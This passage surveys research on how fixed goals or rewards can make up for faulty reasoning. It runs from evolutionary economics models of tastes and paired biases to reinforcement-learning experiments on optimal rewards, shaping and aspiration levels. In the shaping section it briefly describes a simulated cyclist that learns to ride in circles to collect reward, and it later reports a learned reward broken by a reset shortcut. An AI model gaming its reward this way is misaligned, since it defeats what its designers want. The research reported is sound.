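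Schechter's third reason is planning. People who plan a hunt days ahead, or decide what to do if the river floods, have to combine many pieces of information, and the result may matter a lot. They also have time to think, so a slow method is no great disadvantage. Mistakes also accumulate. If a plan depends on five independent conclusions, each with a 71% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 19% of the time. The mushroom picker can tolerate such a rule because each of his walks depends on only one conclusion.

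Schechter offers all this as a sketch of how evolution could have made people good at deduction, and says that other pressures, such as living in groups or tracking animals, might have had the same effect. Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, calls it a toy explanation and suspects that the true one is partly social. The sketch therefore doesn't guarantee that evolved rules of inference are reliable. On this account, unreliable rules stop being good enough when an agent uses the same rule for many subjects and builds long plans on the results.

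### Knowing where a rule works

The man who infers rain from a wet street uses the same rule and wants the same mushrooms in both towns. If a successful walk gains him 1, the rule helps him in one town and harms him in the other, and the only difference is the lorry. Whether affirming the consequent is a useful rule therefore depends on where it is used. The same is true of running from every noise and of eating whatever is red and round.

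An agent that moves between environments could keep such a rule and use it only where it works. If it rains on one night in five, the conclusion that it rained is right more often than wrong when the lorry comes on fewer than a quarter of the other nights. To check this, the agent must know how often it rains and how often the street gets wet without rain. Its belief that rain wets the street includes neither fact. Oaksford and Chater make the same point about a man who plays tennis whenever it is sunny. To infer from his playing that it is sunny, one also has to know how often it is sunny and how often he plays. Changing the agent's goals would not give it this kind of information, and an agent that already had it could work out the probability itself and would no longer need the invalid rule.

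Other ways to restrict the rule take less effort. Schroyens and Schaeken suggest that people search their memories for counterexamples before they accept a conclusion. Someone who remembers the lorry will hesitate to infer rain. In their model, as Oaksford and Chater report it, people find a counterexample to affirming the consequent about 35% of the time and otherwise accept the conclusion. Searching memory works quite well for someone who has lived in the town for years, but a newcomer who has never seen the lorry finds no counterexample and trusts the rule where it is likely to fail.

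Evolution or a designer could also tie the rule to a cue, such as a familiar landscape or a certain kind of subject. The creature might eat red, round things only in woods that look like the one where its ancestors lived. This helps only as long as the rule still works where the cue appears. If red, round, poisonous mushrooms spread into the wood, the creature will eat them because the trees still look the same.

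Finally, the agent could track how often its conclusions turn out to be true, and give up the rule where they usually don't. To do this, it has to find out when it was wrong. The mushroom picker finds out, because he goes to the wood and sees whether there are any mushrooms. The jumpy mouse runs away before it can see whether the shadow was a cat.

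## Desires that make up for poor inference in evolutionary models

The jumpy mouse can't find out how often it has run from a harmless shadow, but natural selection can still change how much it dislikes running. After many generations, the surviving mice dislike it about the right amount. Economists have modeled this process mathematically by treating nature as a designer that gives a creature its utility function once, then leaves it to reason imperfectly and choose for itself. They ask which utility function would give the creature the most descendants.

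### Why value anything except descendants?

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that a creature that fully understood the effects of its actions would do strictly better with a utility function that counted only descendants than with one that also valued food or sex. It would already eat whenever eating helped it reproduce, so a separate liking for food could change its behaviour only by making it eat when that didn't help.

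People want food, warmth and sex for their own sake, and they often have fewer children in order to have more of other things. Food, warmth and sex are *intermediate goals*, which a creature values in themselves although they matter to natural selection only because they lead to descendants. Spurrett (2018) points out in *The Descent of Preferences* that an organism can pursue reproductive success through such goals without having any concept of it.

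One reason for such desires is that a creature has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a choice between two ways of life. The first produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while the second produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. A creature that tries each once, keeps whichever gave it more offspring and tosses a coin if they tie will settle on the worse one a third of the time. It will then average about 1.56 offspring. A creature born preferring the first averages 1.67, and after ten generations at these rates its line would be about twice as numerous as the other creature's.

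Evolution could instead produce creatures with the knowledge they need, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder than producing creatures with the right tastes. If people who like carrots a little more have more children, a taste for carrots will spread, however complicated the reason. To choose carrots because they understood the reason, people would have to be born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body. Similarly, mutation can easily strengthen sexual desire, but it can't easily produce someone who knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth.

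### One rule for two signals

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, a creature gets one chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It doesn't know either probability, but it receives a signal about each, such as the tracks of a rival near the food or signs of a coming drought. It uses a fixed rule to turn each signal into an estimated probability. Reproducing is worth 1 to the creature and not reproducing is worth 0. Eating adds y whether or not it reproduces, and nature sets y.

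The crucial assumption is that the creature must use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable, like someone who has to trust a good thermometer and a bad one equally.

The creature should eat when p is greater than q. It does eat when its estimate of p, plus y, is greater than its estimate of q. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

E[p − q | estimate of p − estimate of q = −y] = 0

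where E stands for the average over all the cases that fit the condition. In other words, the creature should be undecided in just those cases where eating and not eating are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The creature treats both signals as accurate. When the signals are equal, it thinks eating makes no difference, but p then averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. The creature therefore refuses food too often, and the best remedy is to make eating worth 1/3 in itself.

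Replacing the creature's rule with another would not help. If the creature values only reproducing and uses the same rule for both signals, it eats whenever the first signal is higher than the second, because every rule the model allows gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. So even a badly inaccurate rule does no harm if the two signals are equally trustworthy, and the creature then needs no taste for food. It needs one when it trusts some evidence too much compared with other evidence.

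The following table gives the creature's chance of reproducing in this example and in a second place where q is 2/3.

| Belief about not eating | What the creature values | Success where q is 1/3 | Success where q is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the noise at face value | Only reproducing | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Takes the noise at face value | Reproducing, and eating at 1/3 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| Knows the true q | Only reproducing | 55.6% | 72.2% |
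| Knows the true q | Reproducing, and eating at 1/3 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

In the first environment, the taste for food gains the creature 2.5 percentage points, less than half of what it would gain by knowing q. In the second environment, the same taste loses it nearly 7 points, because not eating is often the better choice. The best y there would be −1/3, a distaste for eating.

The table also shows that if the creature corrects its belief but keeps its taste, its success in the first environment falls from 52.5% to 50%. This is because it now eats every time, however dangerous the food is to reach. In the second environment its success rises, because the taste was already harmful there and an accurate belief partly offsets it.

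### Which mistakes a taste corrects

Because y affects a decision only when the creature is nearly undecided, the best y depends on the mistakes it makes in those cases. Evolution can therefore favor a taste for something that creatures overvalue on average. Suppose that when a creature estimates the advantage of eating at d, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5d. If d is usually about 0.5, the creature usually overestimates the advantage, which is really about 0.35. But when d is −0.1, it thinks it shouldn't eat, although eating would gain it 0.05 on average. The best y is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which adds to its usual overestimate.

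The less informative the creature's estimate is, the larger the best y becomes. If the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1d, the best y would be 1, equal to the value of reproduction itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking. People rarely have good evidence that they shouldn't blink, so the urge overrides nearly anything they believe.

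They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose that crossing a swamp full of poisonous snakes kills one time in 1,000 and is otherwise uneventful, whereas eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. Someone who wrongly believes that the mushrooms are safe will nearly always survive the first meal and learn from the illness that they are not. But surviving the swamp doesn't correct a false belief that it is safe, and someone who crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. A built-in fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms. To protect people who wrongly believe that a swamp is safe, the fear has to persist despite their beliefs, so it also persists when someone correctly tells them that a swamp has no snakes.

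### The steak on the table

A single value for eating applies in many situations, and Samuelson and Swinkels find it hard to imagine a creature that reasons badly but makes the same mistakes in all of them. They compare a steak that is ready to eat with one that the creature would have to hunt for. Hunting conditions change from year to year, and the creature can observe them, so it may well be right when it concludes that a hunt would be too dangerous. It is a worse judge of whether to eat available food. A few good years might convince it that food will always be plentiful, even though a famine could come next winter.

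A strong liking for steak would make the creature eat what is in front of it but would also send it on hunts that it rightly thinks are too dangerous. With a weak liking, it would avoid those hunts but might also leave visible steak uneaten. Nature could avoid both problems by making the creature suffer when it does the latter. In one of the paper's examples, eating should get a bonus of 1/8 when the creature must hunt first and 3/8 when the food is at hand. Making eating worth 1/8 and leaving visible food uneaten worth −1/4 produces both bonuses. The penalty doesn't affect the decision to hunt, because no steak is visible at that point.

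The value of a choice then depends on options the creature didn't take. This is familiar, though economists usually regard it as irrational. Guests who can't leave a bowl of cashews alone may be happy for the host to put it away. A dieter might avoid a steakhouse even if she is sure she would order the salad, because eating salad next to a steak is unpleasant.

Samuelson and Swinkels claim that such conflicts can be useful, and that they need not come from a mismatch between ancient desires and modern life. They see a strong urge as some evidence that an action used to be a good idea, but they don't claim that the desires still give good guidance. In their view, a sensible person should consider how far that evidence still applies. They would take a pregnant woman's food cravings seriously, but not the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter. They also don't claim that better information always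 calls for weaker urges, and in one of their examples it calls for stronger ones.

Discomfort at an uneaten steak lets a creature with a fixed utility function act differently in different situations without relying on its judgement. This works as long as the sight and smell of food accompany the kind of mistake that the discomfort evolved to correct. Cookie shops now spread the smell of baking on purpose, so passers-by feel the same discomfort even when eating would do them no good.

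### Stronger desires where the creature knows less

The creature in this model misreads its evidence, whereas the one in Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) reasons correctly from what it sees. It knows about local conditions, such as where there is food today, but lacks facts that only a long history could supply. Those facts have shaped natural selection on its ancestors for as long as the facts have been true.

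If the creature had nature's information as well as its own, it would need to value only offspring. If utility could depend on everything the creature might see, the right action in each case could have a value of 1 and every other action a value of 0. The creature would then be an automaton whose reasoning contributed nothing. Rayo and Robson think that neither case describes people. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how evidence and actions are related, a fixed utility function can still make the creature choose exactly what it would have chosen with both sets of information. This function consists of the number of offspring plus an extra value for each action.

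Their simplest example can be told as a story about an animal storing food. Suppose the animal stores x weeks' worth, the winter lasts w weeks, and fitness falls with the square of the difference. Winters have long averaged 10 weeks, with a variance of 4. The animal doesn't know this and judges only from the autumn weather, which gives it an estimate with a variance of 12. Nature's information is then three times as precise as the animal's, because precision is one divided by the variance. The best utility function is

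−(x − w)² − 3(x − 10)²

The first term is fitness, and the second is an attachment to storing 10 weeks' food. If the weather suggests a six-week winter, the animal stores (6 + 3 × 10)/4 = 9 weeks' worth, which is what it would store if it knew about past winters and weighted them properly. In effect, its goal compensates for its neglect of base rates when it forms its belief.

The 3 in this formula is the precision of nature's information divided by that of the animal's. If the animal judged the weather less accurately, with a variance of 40, the 3 would become 10, even though food would matter no more to its survival. An animal that could predict the winter exactly would have no attachment to any particular amount.

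Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many. Hikers hardly ever have a good reason to approach a bear, so an inborn fear is enough to guide them. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and their own judgment of a crossing is more reliable than an inborn fear would be.

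Rayo and Robson described the result more boldly over time. In the abstract of their April 2013 version, they wrote that the best strength for a preference depends on an outcome's importance and on the agent's ignorance of it. In their 2014 revision, they mention only the ignorance. The earlier wording fits the formula better because the animal values fitness itself, among other things.

Now suppose the climate warms and winters average 4 weeks, varying as much as before. When the weather suggests a four-week winter, the animal stores 8.5 weeks' worth. In the old climate its average squared error was 3, compared with 12 for an animal that relied only on the weather. In the new climate its error is about 23, while the other animal's is still 12. The attachment to 10 weeks reduces the animal's error as long as the average winter has changed by less than 4 weeks.

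If the animal learned about past winters but kept its attachment, it would count those winters twice. In the old climate, after the same autumn weather, it would correctly estimate 9 weeks but store enough for 9.75. Its average squared error would rise from 3 to about 3.6, so correcting only the belief would do a little harm.

Rayo and Robson claim that their mechanism produces the best choices only for hunter-gatherers. They accept that it may not in modern conditions, particularly where contraception is available. In a later abstract, they apply the model to the *demographic transition*, the fall in birth rates that accompanied rising incomes.

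### Do desires still follow fitness?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities make up for the difference between what creatures predict and what happens, but they accuse both pairs of economists of inferring that utility and fitness are unrelated. That would follow only if creatures made their mistakes at random. If creatures tended to underestimate the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones, evolution would make good actions pleasant and bad ones unpleasant, as most people expect.

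This is a good argument against a view that isn't quite in either paper. Rayo and Robson deny that desires are proportional to contributions to fitness, but the two could still be strongly correlated. Samuelson and Swinkels say outright that actions with large average benefits will tend to have large utilities.

Korb and Brumley also simulated creatures that chose between two actions and passed on their utilities to their offspring with small mutations. In one set of runs, the creatures' predictions could not evolve. The average utility they evolved for one of the actions was 0.88 when they underestimated its chance of success, 0.74 when they predicted it accurately, and 0.72 when they overestimated it. If utility only made up for poor prediction, the accurate creatures would not have needed any. They probably evolved it because each action's chance of success stayed the same throughout a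 run, so a creature that simply liked the better action would always choose correctly. Samuelson and Swinkels note that the problem is trivial in such a world, because nature can just reward the right action. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about creatures that have to adapt their choices to changing conditions.

Korb and Brumley speculate that animals were driven by feelings long before they could predict anything. If so, many desires evolved before there was any bad reasoning to make up for, and evolution later fitted reasoning to those desires.

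These stories are all hard to test. *Recent Developments in Evolution* asks whether there is any taste that an evolutionary model could not justify, and leaves the question open. Schulz (2014) argues that moving between biological fitness and economic utility is convincing only in special cases. The models show that certain desires could make up for certain errors, but not that any particular human desire evolved for this purpose.

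### Overestimated ability and dislike of effort

Other economists have studied pairs of biases that evolved together. In 1994, Michael Waldman considered people who overestimate their ability and dislike effort more than its real downsides justify. On its own, the first bias would make them work too much and the second too little.

In a simplified version of his idea, a forager who works for h hours gains h times his ability and loses h²/2 through wear on his body. With an ability of 6, he does best to work for 6 hours, for a net gain of 18. If he thinks his ability is 9, he works for 9 hours and nets only 13.5. If he judges his ability correctly but weighs wear one and a half times as heavily as he should, he works for 4 hours and nets 16. With both biases, he works for 6 hours and nets 18. The two biases cancel out for a forager of any ability, as long as he overestimates it by half.

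But an unbiased forager would do just as well, and better wherever only one of the biases mattered. Suppose the biased forager can jump 6 feet but thinks he can jump 9. When he comes to a ravine 8 feet wide, his dislike of effort is unlikely to stop him from trying to jump it.

Waldman argued that the biases might survive because of sexual reproduction, in which a child can inherit one bias without the other. If an unbiased forager has children with one who has both biases, and each bias is passed on independently, half of the children will have exactly one bias and will do worse than either parent. Waldman called a pair of biases a *second-best adaptation* if each is at its best level given the other. Such a pair can be stable even when having neither bias would be better.

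The forager who learns his true ability is in the same position as a child who inherits only the dislike of effort. His gain falls from 18 to 16, so an accurate belief makes him worse off until he also loses that dislike.

### Traders who overvalue what they own

*The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2018) applies the idea to barter. The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. The *winner's curse* gets its name from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In barter, someone subject to the winner's curse overlooks the fact that people mostly offer to trade the things they least want to keep.

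In the model, two people each own an item and know its quality, but not the quality of the other's. They trade only if both agree. Suppose each item is worth between 20 and 100 to its owner, with all values equally likely, and one and a half times as much to the other person. Sensible traders offer only items worth less than 60 to them. These items are worth 40 on average to their owners, and so 60 to whoever receives them.

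Suppose one trader ignores the fact that others keep their best things. She expects an average item, worth 60 to its owner and 90 to her, so she offers any item of her own worth up to 90. She loses 15 on average when she trades an item worth between 60 and 90. But if she has an endowment effect that makes her own item worth 60 seem worth 90, she offers only items worth up to 60, like a sensible trader.

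The endowment effect works like a compensating goal. Frenkel and colleagues consider it natural to treat the effect as part of a person's preferences, and they show that one fixed form of it corrects the winner's curse across a range of trading conditions. If each item were worth only 1.25 times as much to the other person, the sensible limit would fall to about 33, and the trader with both biases would have the same limit.

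The two biases no longer cancel when quality is visible. Suppose she owns something worth 60 to her, and someone offers her an item plainly worth 80. She values the offered item correctly but overvalues her own at 90, so she refuses the trade and forgoes a gain of 20.

Correcting only her reasoning would leave her worse off. Suppose she learns that people offer their poorer goods, so she correctly expects to receive something worth 60. The endowment effect that made up for her old mistake still makes even her worst item, worth 20, seem worth 60 to her. She therefore stops trading, though sensible trades would gain her 20 on average.

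In Frenkel and colleagues' model, if only barter mattered, every pair of matching biases would do equally well, and so would having neither bias. When they add other activities in which the biases do harm, unbiased people do strictly better. In a standard evolutionary model, where each child copies a single parent, unbiased people then take over. But if children can inherit the two biases from different parents, some of an unbiased newcomer's children will have only one bias and trade badly. Matching biases can therefore last for a very long time. They eventually disappear through a series of small mutations, each of which slightly reduces both biases. The less harm the biases do outside barter, the longer this takes.

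These results depend on barter having been important for long enough to shape human psychology. Frenkel and colleagues cite anthropologists who found that barter was the most common form of trade in societies without writing. Experiments have found that professional traders don't overvalue goods they hold only for resale, which might seem to contradict this explanation. Frenkel and colleagues reply that making things only to sell them is a modern practice, and that people in earlier societies also used the kinds of goods they traded.

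### Distorted chances and distorted values

Florian Herold and Nick Netzer found another partial match in *prospect theory*, which describes how people choose between risky options. In this theory, each additional unit of gain matters less to people than the one before, and they give small probabilities too much weight. Herold and Netzer argue that the distorted probabilities partly make up for the distorted values.

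A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a forager benefits in proportion to the number of fish he catches, but he values a catch by its square root, so 16 fish are worth only four times as much to him as one. He can have one fish for certain or take a 10% chance of 16, which averages 1.6 fish. With accurate probabilities, he values the risky option at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the certain fish at 1, so he wrongly chooses the certain fish. If he also replaces each probability with its square root, he treats 10% as about 32%, values the risky option at about 1.26, and correctly takes it.

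The match is exact for every choice between a certain catch and a single chance of a larger one. But suppose he finds a fishing spot where he catches either 9 fish or 1, with equal probability, for an average of 5. He gives each outcome a weight of about 0.71, so he values the spot at 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1, or about 2.8. He would value a sure 8 fish the same, so he will turn down a sure 7 to fish there. If someone taught him to use accurate probabilities, he would value the spot at 2, the same as a sure 4 fish, and would correctly take the 7, but he would also go back to refusing the 10% chance of 16.

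## Rewards designed for agents that plan or learn badly

The economists' models are theoretical, but computer scientists have built simple programs that plan or learn badly and tested large numbers of goals on them to see which worked best. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a fixed goal can make up for faulty reasoning.

The programs use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. Designers normally reward exactly what they want, such as one point for each worm the agent eats. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg asked whether an agent with limited abilities might eat more worms if its designer also rewarded something else.

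### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto first turned this question into a mathematical problem. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), developed it further. They define the best reward function as

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)], with e drawn from P and h drawn from ⟨A(r), e⟩

A is the agent, with all its limitations, and R is the set of reward functions it can use. P gives the probability of each environment. The designer picks a reward function r for the agent and puts the agent in an environment e. The agent's history, h, is everything it observes and does in its lifetime. ⟨A(r), e⟩ stands for all the histories the agent could have in e with reward function r, each with its probability. F(h) is the benefit, for example the number of worms eaten, and E is the average over environments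 and lifetimes.

R includes the ordinary reward for eating worms, so on average the best reward can't do worse than that one. How much better it does depends on the agent and the environments, because both A and P appear in the formula. The formula maximises only an average, so the best reward can still do serious harm in some environments. Suppose that, compared with the ordinary reward, another reward gains 10 worms in nine environments out of ten and loses 50 in the tenth. It gains 4 worms on average, so by the formula the designer should choose it over the ordinary one.

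In 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* judged agents by their average benefit over a set of environments, using a utility function that the agent might not contain. Singh and his co-authors later treated the agent's goal as something else the designer could adjust.

### Looking for worms

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bird in a world of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the far end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

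The bird learns from experience what each action leads to, and it can plan as far ahead as it needs. But it assumes its current observation is enough to predict what comes next, so it ignores where it has already looked.

If the designer rewards the bird only for eating, the bird probably gets stuck in roughly the following way. It eventually finds a worm in the top corridor and eats it. The next worm is in another corridor, but the bird has learned that stepping to the end of the top corridor sometimes reveals a worm, so it keeps stepping away and back again. Each failure lowers its estimate of the chance, to one in ten and later to one in a thousand, but never to zero. It expects actions it has never tried to leave it where it is, so it has no reason to try them and keeps looking in the one corridor where the worm can't be.

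In lifetimes of 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate an average of 1.1 worms. Birds that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward that the researchers found was

0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from two steps ago earns it about 0.49, and repeating one from 20 steps ago earns about 0.94. Birds with this reward ate about 409 worms. They still expected worms in the wrong places, but their taste for novelty outweighed that expectation and made them search every corridor. The small reward for eating kept them from ignoring the worms they found.

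Better reasoning would have helped them more. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the same novelty reward in runs of 200,000 steps. The bird with this reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. A bird that was rewarded only for eating worms, but kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal, ate about 115. The paper does not report how this second bird would do with the novelty reward. It would probably eat less, because the reward for a meal would be only 0.147, and the reward for an action it hadn't taken for a while would be several times as much.

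### How limited the agent is

In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird can see the worm but can plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, the bird doesn't know which way to go. In this world it never needs to plan more than eight steps ahead.

The researchers searched for the best reward separately for each planning depth. A bird that can't plan moves at random whatever its reward. A bird that can plan eight steps ahead does as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. Between these extremes, rewarding novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limitations and conjecture that an unlimited agent would never need a goal different from its designer's.

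The best reward doesn't always change with the severity of the limitation. The researchers also tested a simulated arm with two joints that has to swing its tip above a line. The ordinary reward penalises the arm for each step it takes. They varied how finely the arm could distinguish positions, and at every setting the best reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward improved learning at every setting except the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the height.

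A short life can also be a limitation, because an agent may die before it has learned what to do. Singh and colleagues put two boxes in the corners of a 36-square room. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. An open box closes again after ten steps on average. The boxes' positions vary between lifetimes, so each agent has to find them for itself.

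The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, none of which could refer to the agent's position. The best one rewarded hungry agents for opening boxes as well as for eating. Agents with this reward learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents didn't take the time to eat.

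In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Agents with the best reward played with them anyway and were ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues think this explains why evolution made play and exploration enjoyable in themselves. But the best reward encouraged opening boxes much less in this version. A hungry agent earned −0.01 for opening a box, compared with −0.05 for being hungry at other times, whereas it had earned 0.1 or 0.2 for opening one when food was available throughout.

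In both versions, the reward reflected the fact that boxes are worth opening, which was true in every room, and the agent learned where the boxes were. The goal could stay fixed because the agent learned whatever varied between environments.

### Extra rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding rewards can easily teach an agent the wrong behaviour. A simulated cyclist rewarded for every metre it rides towards a destination may learn to ride in circles and collect the reward on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem because it never changes which behaviour is best.

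The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a life that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This assumes that the life has no end and that the potentials stay within limits.) The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't favour one course of action over another. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the simplest case, in which γ is 1 and the extra rewards round any loop must add up to zero. The cyclist would then lose as much by riding away from its destination as it gained by riding towards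 it.

This method, called *potential-based shaping*, can help an agent that doesn't plan far ahead. If the agent looks only d steps ahead, the extra rewards in its plan add up to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), where s_d is the last state it considers. A bird that can see the worm but plans only one step ahead will walk straight to it if squares nearer the worm have higher potentials. But the designer must know the layout of the corridors to set those potentials.

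Shaping can't help the bird that keeps checking an empty corridor. That bird plans without limit from a false model of its world, and the potentials cancel in an imaginary future just as they do in a real one, so it would rank its plans exactly as before. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that correcting this bird requires a lasting change in its behaviour, which shaping can't produce. They add that a shaping reward has the same effect as giving a learner different initial expectations, which experience eventually replaces.

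To offset a false belief, a reward must be able to change which plan the agent prefers. Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such rewards, so a designer has to test whether they help or do harm.

### A fixed formula with a moving target

The bird's taste for novelty is a fixed goal because the designer writes the formula once and never revises it. But the formula depends on the bird's history, so the bird may want to visit the top corridor now and the bottom one a few steps later. The same formula can also lead it to different places in different environments.

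A goal of this kind avoids part of Law's difficulty about foresight. The designer of the bird doesn't need to know the right action in advance (for example, which corridor to search next), but whoever lists the wishes of Law's hominid B does.

Sorg and colleagues tested another such formula in two worlds where the bird's model fails for different reasons. The first has a dark room of two squares that the bird can't tell apart. When the bird is rewarded only for eating, it keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it expects to come out on the other side sometimes. In the second, a giant fan blows the bird away from the worm. In the bird's model, the wind can't depend on where the worm is, so the bird keeps trying to push past the fan when it would do better to walk round.

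In both worlds, the best reward had three parts: a moderate reward for eating, a large penalty for going where the bird's predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Without the bonus, a bird that started with no knowledge might never build a model. The researchers made one move in ten fail at random to check that the penalty would apply to false beliefs and not to bad luck. If the bird correctly gives a move a 90% chance of success, its prediction is 0.1 too low nine times out of ten and 0.9 too high the other time, so the errors average zero.

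The researchers then tested each world's best reward in the other world. The table shows worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best reward for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best possible while avoiding the difficult squares | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the world it was not designed for. The same penalty kept the bird out of the dark room in one world and away from the fan in the other, although neither appears in its formula. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. Both worlds have a safe way around the hazard. If the only route to the worm led through the dark room, a bird that strongly disliked the room would probably stay outside and go without food.

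These formulas also depend on accurate records. The bird has to know how long ago it took each action and how far its predictions missed, so Law's hominid with the bad memory could use neither formula. In the corridors, the count of steps shows where the bird has already looked, which is much of the information its reasoning ignored. The better reasoner used the same kind of information to work out where the worm might be. The designer arguably restored the bird's missing memory, but made it affect what the bird wants instead of what it believes.

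### Comparison and habituation

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), used the same approach to investigate two familiar human traits. People get used to good fortune, and they compare what they have with what they hoped for. The researchers gave simulated agents a reward of the form

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the ordinary reward, which is 1 for reaching food. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, so the second term represents habituation. ρ is a fixed aspiration level, so the third term represents comparison. The researchers searched for the best values of ρ and the three weights.

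The agents learned by trial and error in a grid of 49 squares. The table compares agents rewarded only for food with agents rewarded only through the comparison term.

| Environment | Food collected when wanting only food | Food collected with comparison only | Best aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay beside the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 0.9 |
| Each meal sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 772 | 0.05 |
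| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 0.9 |

An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 receives −0.9 on an empty square, so it soon rates that square badly and tries somewhere new. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level also helps when the food moves. In a simpler world of four squares, an agent rewarded only for food would eventually value the food's square at 100 and stay there long after the food had gone. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 would value the square at only 5 and leave much sooner.

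Comparison is a special case of shaping. If every state has the same potential, ρ/(1 − γ), the extra reward is always −ρ. An agent with only the comparison term will therefore learn and behave just like one that wants only food but starts life expecting every action to be worth ρ/(1 − γ). With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this starting value is 90, and no square can be worth more than 100. The designer could have given the agent this very optimistic belief instead of changing its desires.

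The best aspiration level depended heavily on the environment. An agent that can stay beside the food gets nearly 1 per step, but one that has to find its way back after every meal averages about 0.06. In a grid of 169 squares, where food was harder to reach, the best level for agents with only the comparison term was 0.001. If the level is too high, every outcome falls short of it and the agent learns poorly. Even empty squares exceed a level below zero, so the agent will probably never find the food.

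Even the best fixed aspiration level caused trouble in the large grid. In a simplified version, each meal sent the agent back to its starting point, which it had come to rate very badly after repeated visits. It began taking long detours to the food, apparently to put off going back. Habituation prevented this, because finding nothing on a square counts as better than expected when the agent expects the square to be terrible. In the original large grid, adding habituation raised average food from 103 to 130. Unlike the aspiration level, the expected value Q changes as the agent learns, so the habituation term adapts to each environment without anyone adjusting it.

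Dubey and colleagues also found that lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life solved the problem. They note that other environments might need a different schedule.

### Worlds that the search left out

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers tested each reward in the kind of world they had chosen it for. The swap between the dark room and the fan was a small exception. The first experiments also tried every candidate reward, which is impractical for larger problems, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead adjusts the reward during the agent's life, using the agent's experience. Such an agent might cope better with a new environment, but its goal is no longer fixed.

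*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests more directly whether a reward will work somewhere new. It searched for the combination of four general drives that worked best on a set of training tasks, then tested the resulting reward on a task left out of the search. On that task, the reward did better than rewarding the task alone and better than a standard novelty bonus, but worse than a reward based on knowledge of which events mattered there.

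They then gave the agent a reset action that had not been available during the search. Learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one with only the ordinary reward for the task. They conclude that a search of this kind "selects for the environments it is shown, including what they leave out". The formula for the best reward gave worlds with a reset action a probability of zero, so any harm a reward did there did not affect its score.

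Language models can now write reward functions for designers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) scores these functions separately for peak performance and what it calls generalization. For some tasks, including flying a quadcopter, the reward functions could score poorly on generalization even when the best agents trained with them performed very well.

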